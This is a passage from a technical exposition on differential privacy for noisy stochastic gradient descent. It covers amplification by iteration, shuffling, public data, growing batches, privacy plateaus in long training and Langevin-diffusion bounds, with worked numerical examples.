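The condition on σ is more of a problem because it limits α to at most 7.6 in the example with σ = 10. The divergence is then only about 0.0003, but converting it to an (ε, δ) guarantee adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), which is 1.75. The resulting ε is worse than the 0.98 that every record has without amplification. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not improve the (ε, δ) guarantee for a single learning task.

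Their alternative is to draw a number uniformly between 0 and n/2, skip that many records at the start, and run the algorithm to the end on the rest. If the records are independent draws from one distribution, the output has the same distribution as that of a run that stops at a random time in the second half, so the same accuracy bound applies. A skipped record has no effect on the output, and every other record is followed by as many steps as it would be without skipping, so Theorem 23 still holds at every position. On average, the algorithm discards a quarter of the data.

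Another common way to use the accuracy theorem is to publish the average of all the models, but *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Koren and Talwar, 2020) shows that this can lose most of the amplification. Suppose two runs start a distance s apart, with noise of standard deviation τ added at each of 10,000 steps. The first 39 maps leave the model unchanged, and all later maps send every model to zero, as a gradient step of size 1 does on w²/2. The last model then contains no trace of the starting point, but the average still includes the first 39 models, and its divergence is about 5% of the composition bound, αs²/(2τ²). This is about 500 times the iteration theorem's bound for the last model, which is 0.01% of the composition bound. If every map is the identity instead, the average's divergence is only about three times that of the last model.

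### Shuffling the records

If the trainer shuffles the data and keeps the order secret, each record is equally likely to be in any position, so no record is certain to be last.

Sordello, Bu and Dong (2021), in *Privacy Amplification via Iteration for Shuffled and Online PNSGD*, analyse this case. They start from a per-position guarantee by Asoodeh, Diaz and Calmon (2020), in *Privacy Amplification of Iterative Algorithms via Contraction Coefficients*, who fix ε and track δ instead of a Rényi divergence. For the record at position t,

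δ = A · B^(n−t).

Here A is the δ of a single noisy step, in which noise σ hides a gap of 2L. B is the δ with which noise ησ would hide a gap of D, the width of the allowed set (or a slightly smaller gap if the loss is strongly convex). Each later step contributes a factor of B because two models in the set are at most D apart.

For a fixed ε, the δ of a random mixture is at most the average of the δs, with no side condition. With two records, the replaced one comes first half the time and last half the time, so δ is at most (AB + A)/2. With n records the average is

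δ = A(1 − B^n)/(n(1 − B)),

the same for everyone. Sordello and colleagues present this as better than the earlier bound for random stopping, A/(n(1 − B)). But they also point out that the earlier proof really gives a numerator of 1 − B^(n+1−t), and for the first record that makes the two bounds equal. So in the worst case the two methods have the same guarantee, and the advantage of shuffling is that it uses all the data. In their experiments on linear and logistic regression, shuffling achieved a lower loss than random stopping, and its results varied less.

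The formula gives very little amplification at ordinary settings, because B is close to 1 unless one draw of noise is comparable in size to the allowed set. In those regression experiments, the set has diameter 2 and the noise per step is at most 0.0025, so for practical purposes B is 1 and δ equals A. To keep δ small as n grows, Sordello and colleagues let σ shrink so slowly that 1 − B is proportional to 1/n. With the constants from their plots, training on a million records requires noise of about 0.27D in every coordinate at every step, and the last draw alone would move the published model far from where training had brought it.

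The same averaging works much better with Theorem 23, which does not involve D. At a given ε, a record with k draws of noise to hide it has

δ_k = exp(−(ε − c)²/(4c)), where c = 2L²/(kσ²).

In the example with σ = 10, the average of δ_k over all 10,000 positions is 10⁻⁵ when ε is about 0.46. Shuffling therefore gives every record an ε of about 0.46, compared with 0.98 for the last record in a fixed order. Random stopping also has a worst case of about 0.46. The figure of 1.75 above overstated the privacy loss because it came from averaging Rényi divergences.

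Shuffling improves privacy because a record rarely lands in a bad position. It comes last with probability 1/n, so its δ in that position can be about n times the target. Shuffling helps less the further δ lies below 1/n. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the last record in a fixed order has an ε of 1.23, and shuffling lowers it only to 0.88.

A secret random order also helps when every intermediate model is public. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, consider n records that each pass through a step with ε₀-differential privacy. Shuffling them first gives an ε of order (1 − e^(−ε₀)) · √(e^(ε₀) ln(1/δ)/n). For small ε₀ this improves ε by a factor of about √n, as sampling does, but the e^(ε₀) term makes the bound useless when the noise is weak. *Amplifying Rényi Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (2019) also lets the trainer release every model, and it does not require convexity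 or smoothness. Its guarantees are nearly those of sampling, but they require a slight change to the shuffling procedure.

The difference between ordinary shuffling and independent sampling can be large. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, found that trainers who shuffled their data but reported the ε for independent sampling could overstate their privacy guarantees by a factor of up to four. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, proved that substantial gaps remain over many passes. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Shuffling* (2026) gives closed-form bounds for shuffling itself, which apply when the noise is at least √(3/ln M) times the clipping threshold, where M is the number of steps in a pass. For 10,000 steps, the noise must be at least 0.57 times the threshold.

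Sordello and colleagues also study data that keep arriving, which the trainer cannot shuffle. They let the noise shrink slightly faster with each new record, so the trainer never has to restart to recalibrate it. An early record's δ then levels off above zero, because later noise draws become too small to keep improving the record's protection.

### Many tasks on the same people

Random stopping does help when a trainer fits many models to the same records, for example to predict thousands of outcomes from one group of patients. Under composition, k tasks require √k times as much noise as one. With random stopping, a record that comes last in one task will usually be far from the end in the others. Over 10,000 tasks on 10,000 people, each record comes last about once on average.

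Feldman and colleagues add up the random-stopping bounds and find that

σ = 4L√(q ln(1/δ))/ε, with q = max(2k ln n/n, 2 ln(1/δ)),

is enough for the k models together to have (ε, δ)-DP, for ε below 1. The number of tasks affects the noise only when the first term in q is the larger one. With n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that happens at about 12,500 tasks. Up to that point, an extra task costs nothing.

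The constants are less favourable. With ε just below 1 and L = 1, the formula for random stopping requires σ to be about 65. Under the ordinary analysis, a single task needs only about 9.8, and composition over k tasks multiplies this by √k, reaching 65 at about 44 tasks. Composition therefore needs less noise for ten tasks. For 10,000 tasks, it would require σ = 980, about 15 times as much as random stopping.

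### Ending on public data

A trainer may also have some records that need no protection, such as data from volunteers or from the developers of a product. If the last m records in the order are public, even the last private record has m further draws of noise after it. The noise per step can then be about √m times smaller at the same ε. It is enough to set

σ = 2L√(2 ln(1.25/δ)/m)/ε.

(Corollary 31 of the 2018 paper prints this without the 2 under the root, but its accuracy bound includes it.) If the allowed models lie in a ball of radius R, the expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most

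(4√2 · RL/√n) · √(1 + 8d ln(1.25/δ)/(mε²)),

where d is the number of parameters. The first factor is the bound for the same algorithm without noise, and the second is the price of privacy. Once m reaches the order of d ln(1/δ)/ε², the second factor is a constant.

With 100 parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, about 9,400 public records reduce the second factor to √2. The noise is then 0.1L in each coordinate, so its total length is about that of the largest possible gradient. Without public data, the corresponding bound has a factor of 97. In a dataset of a million records, making fewer than 1% public removes nearly the whole difference.

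This needs the public records to come from the same distribution as the private ones, because the last 9,400 steps use only public records. It also needs a smooth loss. Smoothing a loss with corners adds an error, which the larger noise outweighs in the other applications but which can become the main error here. Feldman and colleagues avoid this for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, by smoothing along a single dimension.

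Later work has made the result about public data less important than it first seemed. The 2018 paper takes the provable error of private training without public data to be of order √(d/n). As Feldman, Koren and Talwar recount, Bassily and colleagues showed in 2019 that the best achievable error is of order 1/√n + √d/(εn), ignoring factors that depend on δ. With a million records and 100 parameters, the second term is far smaller than the first, so a good private algorithm is already almost as accurate as a non-private one, and public data can do little to close the difference.

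Ullah, Menart and colleagues (2024) prove in *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* that, when the public data is labelled and comes from the same distribution as the private data, no algorithm can beat the better of two simple strategies by more than a constant factor. The strategies are to treat all the data as private or to discard the private data. Putting public data last improves a particular one-pass algorithm, but it therefore cannot beat the best private algorithms by more than a constant factor. Unlabelled public data can help more. For generalized linear models, Ullah and colleagues use about εn unlabelled public records, where n is now the number of private records, to find a low-dimensional space in which to train, and the error then no longer grows with the number of parameters.

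Jiang, Sharma and colleagues use amplification by iteration to study the accuracy of private training on shuffled data in *The Cost of Shuffling in Private Gradient Based Optimization* (2025). In *Improving the Convergence of Private Shuffled Gradient Methods with Public Data* (2026), the same researchers alternate steps on private and public data and report lower error than several baselines.

### Training across many devices

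When records stay on people's own devices, an eavesdropper can often see which devices are communicating, even if the messages are encrypted. Hiding which devices take part in a step would require every device to send something at every step. That is impractical with millions of devices, so amplification by sampling, which depends on this secrecy, is hard to use.

Amplification by iteration holds even if an eavesdropper knows exactly who took part and when. Each step involves only the devices in its batch, so the amount of communication depends on the batch size. Each device can add its own noise. Even if someone obtains all the intermediate models, every record still has the one-step guarantee of 2αL²/σ².

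The model must stay secret until enough further steps have passed. This is hard to ensure when the model travels from device to device. The device at step t + 1 needs the model from step t to compute its gradient, and if it can read that model, only one draw of noise protects record t from the device's owner. Feldman and colleagues assume that the intermediate computations are secret and note that this rules out standard federated learning. They suggest secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let devices compute a result together without any of them seeing the intermediate values. This adds computation and communication.

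### Growing batches

A record near the end has little noise added after it, and none of the methods above compensate for this. Feldman, Koren and Talwar do so by reducing the influence of late records. Replacing one record in a batch of B moves the model by at most 2ηL/B, so late steps can use larger batches.

Their general bound also allows the step size and the noise to vary. For a record in the batch at step t out of T, it is

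D_α ≤ 2αL²η_t²/(B_t² · (η_t²σ_t² + … + η_T²σ_T²)).

The noise added to the model at step s has standard deviation η_sσ_s, so a shrinking step size weakens the protection of early records. If the step size falls to a tenth of its earlier value, each later noise draw adds a hundredth as much variance to the sum.

With constant η and σ, the bound becomes 2αL²/(B_t²σ²(T + 1 − t)). Making B_t proportional to 1/√(T + 1 − t) cancels the dependence on t, and every record gets the same guarantee. Feldman, Koren and Talwar call this schedule Snowball-SGD. They set σ = L/√d and

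B_t = 2√(d/(T + 1 − t))/ρ, rounded up,

which gives a Rényi bound of αρ²/2 for everyone.

We can apply this to the σ = 0.1 column of the table, where the first record had an ε of 0.98 and the last had 296. Let d = 100, L = 1, T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.2. The first step uses one record, the 100th from the end uses 10, the fourth from the end uses 50, and the last uses 100. In the last step, a batch of 100 divides the Rényi bound by 10,000, which makes up for the 9,999 missing draws of noise. Every record now has an ε of at most 0.98, with a hundredth of the noise that the last record needed on its own. The pass uses about 26,300 records instead of 10,000 because of the larger batches near the end.

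Feldman, Koren and Talwar also had to show that the last model is accurate, since publishing the average could give up the privacy gain. With a constant step size, the known bound for the last model is worse than the bound for the average by a factor of about ln n. A schedule by Jain and colleagues that repeatedly halves the step size towards the end removes this factor. The smaller steps weaken the later noise, and batches about 3.5 times as large compensate for it. The expected loss then exceeds the best possible by an amount of order

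DL · (1/√n + √d/(ρn)),

which is optimal. The algorithm needs no public data and computes only one gradient per record, whereas the earlier algorithm that achieved this rate could need as many as n^(3/2) gradients. The smoothness β may be as large as about (L/D) · min(√n, ρn/√d), a limit that rises with the amount of data.

A pass with growing batches can still take a number of steps proportional to n, which is slow when each step requires a round of communication. Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and Thakurta (2024), in *Optimal Rates for O(1)-Smooth DP-SCO*, reach the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors with √n steps of √n records each, or about 160 steps for 26,300 records. Their method combines accelerated gradient descent with noise correlated between steps. With clipping, its privacy guarantee also covers non-convex losses.

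## Does longer training always leak more?

Most training makes many passes over the data and uses every record in each one, so every record's last use comes in the final pass. A single pass is enough for the best worst-case accuracy, but Altschuler and Talwar point out that real problems are rarely worst cases and that further passes usually improve the model. How do those extra passes affect privacy?

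The 2018 theorem allows several replaced maps, and in an appendix Feldman and colleagues apply it to n passes in a fixed order. Each use of the replaced record opens another gap of up to 2ηL. The noise has n steps to remove that gap before the next use, so it removes 2ηL/n per step. Only n + 1 − t steps follow the start of the last use, and the shares there are larger. For E passes the same argument gives

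D_α ≤ (2αL²/σ²) · ((E − 1)/n + 1/(n + 1 − t)).

Composition gives a bound of 2αL²E/σ² for E passes, so with amplification by iteration, each additional pass adds only 1/n as much to the bound. But every pass still adds the same amount, so the bound grows without limit. The bound from amplification by sampling followed by composition grows in the same way.

For some problems, the privacy loss does grow with the number of passes. With linear losses and no boundary, the case in which the single-pass bound is exact, replacing the first record can add 2ηL to the distance between the means of the two runs in every pass. After E passes, the means are 2ηLE apart, and the noise has standard deviation ησ√(nE). The divergence is therefore 2αL²E/(nσ²), exactly what the formula gives for t = 1. No better proof can remove the growth in this case, because the two models keep moving apart as training continues.

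The projection step in noisy SGD keeps the model inside a bounded set, which limits how far apart two training runs can drift, but before 2022 nobody had used this fact to bound the privacy loss. Proofs that the loss of privacy stays bounded as training continues existed only for strongly convex loss functions. For functions that are merely convex, Altschuler and Talwar considered it plausible that a model could slowly memorise its training data over a long run.

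### A bound that stops growing

Their theorem rules this out. Take convex, L-Lipschitz, β-smooth losses on a convex set of diameter D, meaning that no two allowed models are more than D apart. Each step draws a random batch of b records, and the step size is at most 2/β. Then, up to a constant factor, the final model satisfies

D_α ≲ (αL²/(n²σ²)) · min(T, Dn/(Lη)).

Altschuler, Bok and Talwar (2024), in *On the Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent for Convex Optimization*, published the journal version.

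For short runs, this is the familiar bound, which grows in proportion to T. It stops growing after about Dn/(Lη) steps. Bounds from the alternative diffusion arguments instead approach their plateau exponentially, as *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* notes.

The threshold comes from how fast one record can move the model across the set. The record enters a batch with probability b/n, and when it does, it moves the model by at most ηL/b, which averages to at most ηL/n per step. At that rate, crossing a set of diameter D takes Dn/(Lη) steps. By then the two runs could be at opposite ends of the set, where they can't move any further apart.

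### Forgetting all but the last R steps

The proof covers only the last R steps in detail, for a number R to be chosen later. The only fact it uses about the earlier steps is that they leave both models in the allowed set, so the models are at most D apart at step T − R, however long the run has been. A shift of D is therefore enough to move one distribution onto the other, so the shifted Rényi divergence starts at zero, with a shift of D still to be removed.

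During the last R steps, the noise has to hide both the old distance D and the fact that the two runs still use different datasets. Altschuler and Talwar split the noise in two. A Gaussian draw with variance σ² has the same distribution as the sum of two independent Gaussian draws, each with variance σ²/2, so one draw can hide the distance and the other the difference in datasets.

**The different datasets.** This part uses amplification by sampling. The batch contains the replaced record with probability b/n, and the record then changes the average gradient by at most 2L/b. If the noise is large enough, the Rényi cost of a sampled step is at most 2α times the square of the probability times the square of the gap measured in standard deviations of the noise. With variance σ²/2, this is

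2α · (b/n)² · (2L/b)² · 2/σ² = 16αL²/(n²σ²).

The batch size cancels because a larger batch includes the record more often but gives it less weight. Over R steps, the privacy loss is 16αL²R/(n²σ²), which grows with R.

Amplification by iteration bounds the privacy loss from the old distance. The other half of the noise, which enters the model with variance η²σ²/2, removes D/R of the shift at each step. By the earlier bound for two runs with different starting points, this loss is at most αD²/(η²σ²R) after R steps, and this bound falls as R grows.

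The published argument has a small gap where it combines the two parts. It fixes the sampling half of the noise for all R steps at once and then treats the distribution of the other half as unchanged. But in one of the runs, the sampling half contains a correction that depends on the current model and batch, so fixing that half also changes the distribution of the batches and of the remaining noise.

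Accounting for both terms one step at a time closes the gap. Let V be the shifted version of one run's model just before a step. Given any value of V, the updates on the two datasets differ only by one sampled, noisy gradient, which adds 16αL²/(n²σ²) to the divergence bound. The other half of the noise is independent of V, the batch and the half used with the sampled gradient, so it can mask a displacement of D/R, which adds the usual term. The composition rule adds both terms to the divergence from the previous step, and the total after R steps is the same as before.

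### Choosing R

The whole bound is now

D_α ≤ (α/σ²) · (16L²R/n² + D²/(η²R)).

The product of the two terms in brackets does not depend on R, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at R = Dn/(4ηL), where each term is 4DL/(ηn). The bound becomes

D_α ≤ 8αDL/(ησ²n).

Bravo, Flores-Mella and Guzmán (2025), in *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm*, get the same R when they track the constants through the proof. Splitting the noise evenly is also the best choice here, because the minimum over R is inversely proportional to the product of the two standard deviations.

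For shorter runs, amplification by sampling alone gives a tighter bound. All of the noise is then used for sampling, and the bound on privacy loss after T steps is 8αL²T/(n²σ²). This bound grows linearly with T and equals the plateau at T = Dn/(Lη).

The sampling lemma requires σ > 8√2 · L/b and limits α, though the limit on α rarely matters at ordinary values of ε and δ. Altschuler and Talwar also give a version for numerical computation that has neither restriction.

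### How long is long?

With n = 10,000 records, batches of b = 100, L = 1, D = 10 and η = 0.1, the plateau begins after 10 · 10,000/0.1 = 1,000,000 steps, or 10,000 passes at 100 steps per pass. The table shows ε for σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Steps | Passes | ε from sampling and composition | ε with the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
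| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 27 | 2.0 |

A trainer who stops after 100 passes gains nothing from the theorem. Reaching the plateau takes Db/(Lη) passes. Smaller batches, larger steps or a smaller constraint set reduce this number, but the number of records n has no effect on it. With single-record batches, the same example would reach the plateau after 100 passes, but the sampling lemma would then require σ above 11.

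The step sizes that theory recommends make the threshold harder to reach. In the classical accuracy theorem that Feldman and colleagues use, the step size for a ball of diameter D is at most D/(L√T), and noise makes it smaller still. Substituting this into Dn/(Lη) gives a threshold of at least n√T steps. A run of T steps passes this threshold only if T exceeds n², which is 100 million in the example.

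The noise that keeps the plateau low also reduces accuracy. The plateau's height and the excess loss that the noise causes in a long run both depend on the step size and the noise only through ησ². For a bowl-shaped loss with d parameters, small steps and no randomness from the batches, the excess loss is about dησ²/4. With 100 parameters, it is 2.5 in the example, a quarter of the largest difference in loss that the set allows. Halving the excess loss by lowering ησ² doubles the Rényi bound at the plateau.

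The plateau is proportional to D, so a smaller set gives a better privacy guarantee, though it must still contain a good model. Earlier analyses showed only that projection does not harm privacy. Altschuler and Talwar consider the bounded set a mild requirement, because accuracy guarantees for convex losses already depend on a similar distance. If the right size is unknown, a trainer can try several sizes and choose among the results privately, which weakens the privacy guarantee by a constant factor.

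For ordinary DP-SGD, keeping the parameters in a bounded set requires an additional operation. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, call this "double clipping" because the trainer must limit the parameters as well as the gradients. They add that studies requiring it have rarely examined its effect on accuracy. Gradient clipping can also break the convexity that the theorem needs, which is one reason training systems still count every step toward the privacy loss.

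### Two walks in an interval

To check whether a better proof could lower the plateau, Altschuler and Talwar construct two datasets whose trained models are provably hard to make indistinguishable. The model is a single number between −D/2 and D/2. In one dataset every loss is zero, so the model follows a random walk driven only by noise, and the projection keeps it within the interval. The other dataset differs in one record, whose loss has slope −L. Each batch that includes this record moves the model right by ηL/b. A batch includes it with probability b/n, so the walk drifts right by an average of ηL/n per step.

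An observer can try to tell the two walks apart by checking whether the final model is positive. The unbiased walk starts at zero, so by symmetry it ends positive with probability 1/2. The biased walk should end positive much more often, but its exact distribution is hard to compute because the clamping at both ends interacts with the noise.

The proof gets round this with a third walk that is always at or to the left of the biased one:

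1. Start it 0.75Dn/(Lη) steps before the end, at the leftmost point of the interval.
2. Give it the same pushes and the same noise as the biased walk, but do not clamp it on the left. It starts no further right than the biased walk, and clamping on the left could only move it to the right, so it can never overtake.
3. Add up the drift, which comes to 0.75D on average. The third walk should therefore finish near −D/2 + 0.75D = D/4.
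4. Check that it almost never reaches the right end on the way. If it does not, its final position is just the starting point plus the pushes plus a Gaussian, and we can calculate the chance that it is positive.

With the constants in the proof, the third walk ends in the right half with probability at least about 0.9, and the biased walk is at least as likely to end there. Under (0.1, 0.01)-DP, the biased walk's probability could be at most 0.5 · e^0.1 + 0.01, or about 0.56. For runs that end before the plateau, composition gives a lower bound that grows with T. If a short run leaked much less than this bound, chaining several would give a long run that leaks less than the lower bound from the two walks.

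The lower bound holds only when the noise is small, which limits its usefulness to someone training a model. Over those 0.75Dn/(Lη) steps, the accumulated noise must have a standard deviation of at most about 3% of D, because more noise would hide the drift. Write k = DL/(ησ²n), so that the upper bound is 8αk. The condition then requires k to be at least 750, which makes the upper bound at least 6,000α, too large to provide any meaningful privacy guarantee. Altschuler and Talwar did not try to optimise the constants, but better constants would not remove the problem, because useful privacy needs a small k, and the accumulated noise is then larger than the set.

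When k is small, these two walks are much harder to tell apart than the upper bound suggests. If each step is short compared with the interval, the unbiased walk settles into a nearly uniform distribution, and the biased walk into one with density proportional to e^(2kx/D). In the example with σ = 1, k is 0.01, so the two densities differ by at most about 1% anywhere. Their Rényi divergence is roughly αk²/6, or 0.000017α, compared with the theorem's bound of 0.08α. The walks also settle within about 10,000 steps rather than a million. The theorem proves that the privacy loss stops growing, but the lower bound does not show that the loss plateaus as high as 8αDL/(ησ²n) at practical noise levels.

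### Strongly convex losses

If the losses are m-strongly convex, each step shrinks the old distance as well as hiding it. The exact factor for a shrinking gap, with c = 1 − ηm as before, replaces 1/R in the second term:

D_α ≤ (α/σ²) · (16L²R/n² + (D²/η²) · (1 − c²)/(c^(−2R) − 1)).

The second term now falls exponentially in R instead of like 1/R, so it becomes negligible after far fewer steps. The threshold drops from Dn/(Lη) to the order of 1/(ηm), times a logarithm of the other quantities.

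With m = 0.1 in the running example, 1/(ηm) is 100 steps, or one pass, but the logarithm is large enough that the best R is about 850. The plateau is 0.00014α, which sampling and composition reach after about 1,800 steps, or 18 passes. Giving less of the noise to the old distance reduces this to about 11 passes. Even at 18 passes, the plateau comes early enough to matter in real training. The corresponding ε is about 0.1, compared with 2.0 without strong convexity.

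Because the plateau is lower, a trainer can add less noise. At σ = 0.3, ε is still only about 0.3. By the estimate above, the excess loss that noise causes in a 100-parameter model falls from 2.5 to about 0.2.

Strong convexity also makes the bounded set unnecessary. Altschuler and Talwar argue that a run is unlikely to travel further than roughly Tη(L + σ) from its start. This distance can replace D, and the threshold depends on it only logarithmically. A simpler argument removes the dependence on T as well. If the two runs use the same batches and the same noise, each step multiplies the gap between them by at most c and adds at most 2ηL/b, so the gap never exceeds 2L/(bm). In the example, this bound is 0.2, compared with D = 10. Using it in place of D, with an even split of the noise, moves the start of the plateau from 18 passes to about 10.

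Most losses are not strongly convex by themselves, but a trainer can make them so by adding a penalty of (m/2)‖w‖² on large parameters. The penalty makes the gradients longer, which would normally raise L. Altschuler and Talwar observe that the privacy bound can still combine this m with the L of the original loss. The proof uses L only to limit how far apart two records' gradients can be, and the penalty adds the same amount to both gradients, so it cancels in their difference.

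### Batches in a fixed order

Many systems go through the data in a fixed cycle instead of drawing random batches. The plateau survives, with an additional term:

D_α ≲ (αL²/σ²) · (1/b² + (1/n²) · min(T, Dn/(Lη))).

The 1/b² term comes from the records in the last batch. Only one draw of noise hides their latest contribution, however long training runs, because some batch is always last. In the example with σ = 1, a record in the last batch has a Rényi loss of 0.0002α from its latest use alone. With random batches, the bound after one pass is 0.000008α, which is 25 times smaller. The 1/b² term is the larger of the two until T reaches (n/b)², which is 10,000 steps or 100 passes. In much longer runs, the choice of order makes little difference.

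The proof is simpler than the one for random batches. Only the intermediate models are secret, so the proof needs no sampling argument. The noise removes the old distance D in equal shares, and it also removes each new gap of 2ηL/b during the following cycle. The proof also doesn't need the restrictions on σ and α.

Training on all the data at every step is the special case b = n. The proof then doesn't have to split the noise, so the plateau is about 4αDL/(ησ²n), half the value for random batches.

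### Shrinking step sizes

Practitioners often reduce the step size during training so that the model converges. As in a single pass, this also shrinks the noise added in later steps, so it takes more steps to hide the distance D.

If the step size at step t is proportional to t^(−c), where c is now an exponent between 0 and 1, the threshold Dn/(Lη) is calculated with the final step size. Because the step size keeps falling, the bound continues to grow beyond the threshold, like T^c, and ε grows like T^(c/2). With c = 1/2, a run four times as long doubles the Rényi bound and raises ε by a factor of about 1.4, whereas under composition ε would double.

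The threshold also rises as the step size shrinks. If the step size in the running example starts at 0.1 and falls like 1/√t, the threshold is 1,000,000 · √T, which T reaches only after 10¹² steps. So for merely convex losses, a schedule that helps the model converge can mean that training ends before the slower growth begins.

### Losses with corners

The theorem assumes smooth losses because a gradient step on a loss with a corner can push two models apart. Bravo and colleagues show that, for any convex, L-Lipschitz loss, two models a distance s apart are at most √(s² + (2ηL)²) apart after a step. Even if the noise removes the whole shift, the next step can create a new one, although both runs use the same record.

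They find that the best way to share the removal among the steps adds 4αL² ln(eR)/σ² to the plateau. In the example this is about 54α, compared with 0.08α for smooth losses, and it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Since neither this choice of shares nor the inequality for the distance can be improved, they conclude that the failure comes from the iteration method itself. This doesn't show that long training on such losses is unsafe.

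Losses between these extremes have gradients that change by at most M · s^p over a distance s, with p between 0 and 1. Smooth losses have p = 1, and p = 0 allows corners. With p = 1/2 and M = 2, the additional term in the example is 0.18α, which gives a plateau of about 0.26α. In the cases that Bravo and colleagues plot, the bound is almost the same as for smooth losses when p is at least 0.7. If a loss has corners, the trainer can smooth it first and accept the resulting error, as in the single-pass case. But more accurate smoothing requires smaller steps, which raise the plateau and delay it.

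## What other arguments cover the final model alone?

All the bounds for the final model so far come from the shifted divergence. Other researchers have reached similar results by tracking the divergence in continuous time, measuring how much each step reduces the influence of its input, or adding all the noise before training begins.

### Training as a diffusion

Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, study noisy gradient descent that uses all n records at every step. They replace each step with a short continuous motion that ends with the same distribution. In this motion, called a Langevin diffusion, the model moves toward lower loss while random noise continually perturbs it. They then ask how fast the Rényi divergence between two runs on neighbouring datasets rises or falls.

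At the start of each step, both runs move by the average of the two datasets' gradients. This cannot increase the divergence, because the map is the same for both. The remaining difference between the gradients then pushes the runs apart gradually as the noise is added. The Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density drifts and spreads, gives the rate at which the divergence changes. The gradient difference raises the divergence at a limited rate, and the noise lowers it more quickly when the ratio of the two densities varies steeply.

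Ignoring the effect of the noise gives back the composition bound. To do better, the proof has to show that a large divergence makes the ratio steep, and some distributions violate this. If the models fall into two distant clumps, the ratio can be 1.5 throughout one clump and 0.5 throughout the other, and change only in the nearly empty space between them. Noise then barely reduces the divergence. A log-Sobolev inequality rules this out by requiring, for every smooth function f,

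E[f² ln f²] − E[f²] · ln E[f²] ≤ (2/κ) · E‖∇f‖².

The left side measures how much f² varies overall, and the right side measures its slope. A Gaussian with variance s² satisfies the inequality with κ = 1/s². Chourasia and colleagues prove that the inequality holds with κ = m/(ησ²) throughout training if the losses are m-strongly convex and β-smooth, the step size is below 1/β, and the starting model is drawn from a suitable Gaussian.

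In terms of steps, each one then adds at most 4αL²/(n²σ²) to the bound and removes a fraction of about ηm/2 of what is already there. The solution is

D_α ≤ (8αL²/(ηmσ²n²)) · (1 − e^(−ηmT/2)).

For short runs, this bound is twice the composition bound, because the proof uses half of the noise's smoothing effect to control the gradient difference. It becomes the tighter of the two after about 3.2/(ηm) steps. If the previous section's running example (n = 10,000, L = σ = 1, η = m = 0.1) used full batches, this would happen after 320 steps, and the bound would level off at 0.000008α.

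Chourasia and colleagues check the formula using the squared distance between the model and each record as the loss. With this loss, the model's distribution stays Gaussian in both runs, so the divergence can be computed exactly. The bound is within a factor of four of their lower bound at every step, and for small ηm its plateau is about twice the exact value.

They also use the plateau to choose how long to train. For a target Rényi bound ε at order α, they take (2β²/m²) · ln(n²ε/(αd)) steps, which gives the best possible dependence of the excess training loss on n and d. The number of gradient computations grows like n ln n, compared with n² for an earlier noisy SGD algorithm. The plateau contributes little to this reduction, because at that number of steps the composition bound is only ln(n²ε/(αd))/4 times the plateau, or 2.3 times with n = 10,000, d = 100 and ε = 0.01α. Most of the reduction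 must come from the larger, constant step size.

### Diffusions with mini-batches

The simplest extension to mini-batches treats the batch containing the replaced record as the whole dataset, with b records instead of n. In the running example, with b = 100, the bound plateaus at 0.08α and is worse than the composition bound for about the first 300 passes. The bound is this high because it leaves out the noise from all the batches that don't contain the record.

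Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, take that noise into account. If a step doesn't use the record, both runs go through the same gradient map and then receive noise. They treat this noise as a diffusion without drift and use the log-Sobolev inequality to bound how much it reduces the divergence between the runs. If a step uses the record, they add its privacy loss by composition.

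Suppose the batches come in a fixed order and k steps remain in the pass, counting the record's own. A single use of the record then costs

r_k = (2αL²/(b²σ²)) · c^(2(k−1))/(1 + c² + … + c^(2(k−1))), with c = 1 − ηm.

This is exactly the divergence between two Gaussian walks that multiply by c at each step, and as c approaches 1 it becomes the 2018 bound for one pass. So the diffusion and shifted-divergence proofs agree here. When the number of steps per pass, N = n/b, is even, each earlier pass adds r_(N/2), multiplied by c^N for every full pass in between. These terms form a geometric series, so their sum converges.

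In the example, the bound levels off within a few passes. For δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives an ε of about 0.014 for the first batch and about 0.097 for the last. Composition in the same fixed order would give an ε of 0.98 after 100 passes. If the trainer shuffles the records once, keeps the order secret and reuses the same batches in every pass, every record has an ε of about 0.076.

Ye and Shokri also cover batches drawn afresh at every step, but their result is weaker because their recursion multiplies the privacy loss of a step by b/n, whereas the best results for a single sampled step multiply it by about (b/n)². They say this leaves room for improvement.

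They apply the theorem to logistic regression by limiting the length of each feature vector, which makes the loss smooth, and adding a penalty on large parameters, which makes it strongly convex. They also clip each record's gradient before adding the penalty's gradient, and state that this preserves m-strong convexity. This is true for two classes but can fail for three or more. For example, if the predicted probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, moving the three class scores in the direction (−0.82, 0.67, 0.16) changes the clipped gradient in a way that has a slightly negative inner product with the movement, which is impossible for the gradient of a convex loss. With three or more classes, the guarantee therefore needs a smaller value of m or a different argument.

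*Differential Privacy Guarantees for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Ryffel, Bach and Pointcheval, 2022) also extends the diffusion argument to random batches, and allows the step size to vary. Its first version gives mini-batch training the same form of guarantee as full-batch training. Ye and Shokri object that the proof uses a log-Sobolev constant that Chourasia and colleagues established only for full batches. With random batches, the model's distribution is a mixture over all possible sequences of batches, and this mixture can have a worse constant.

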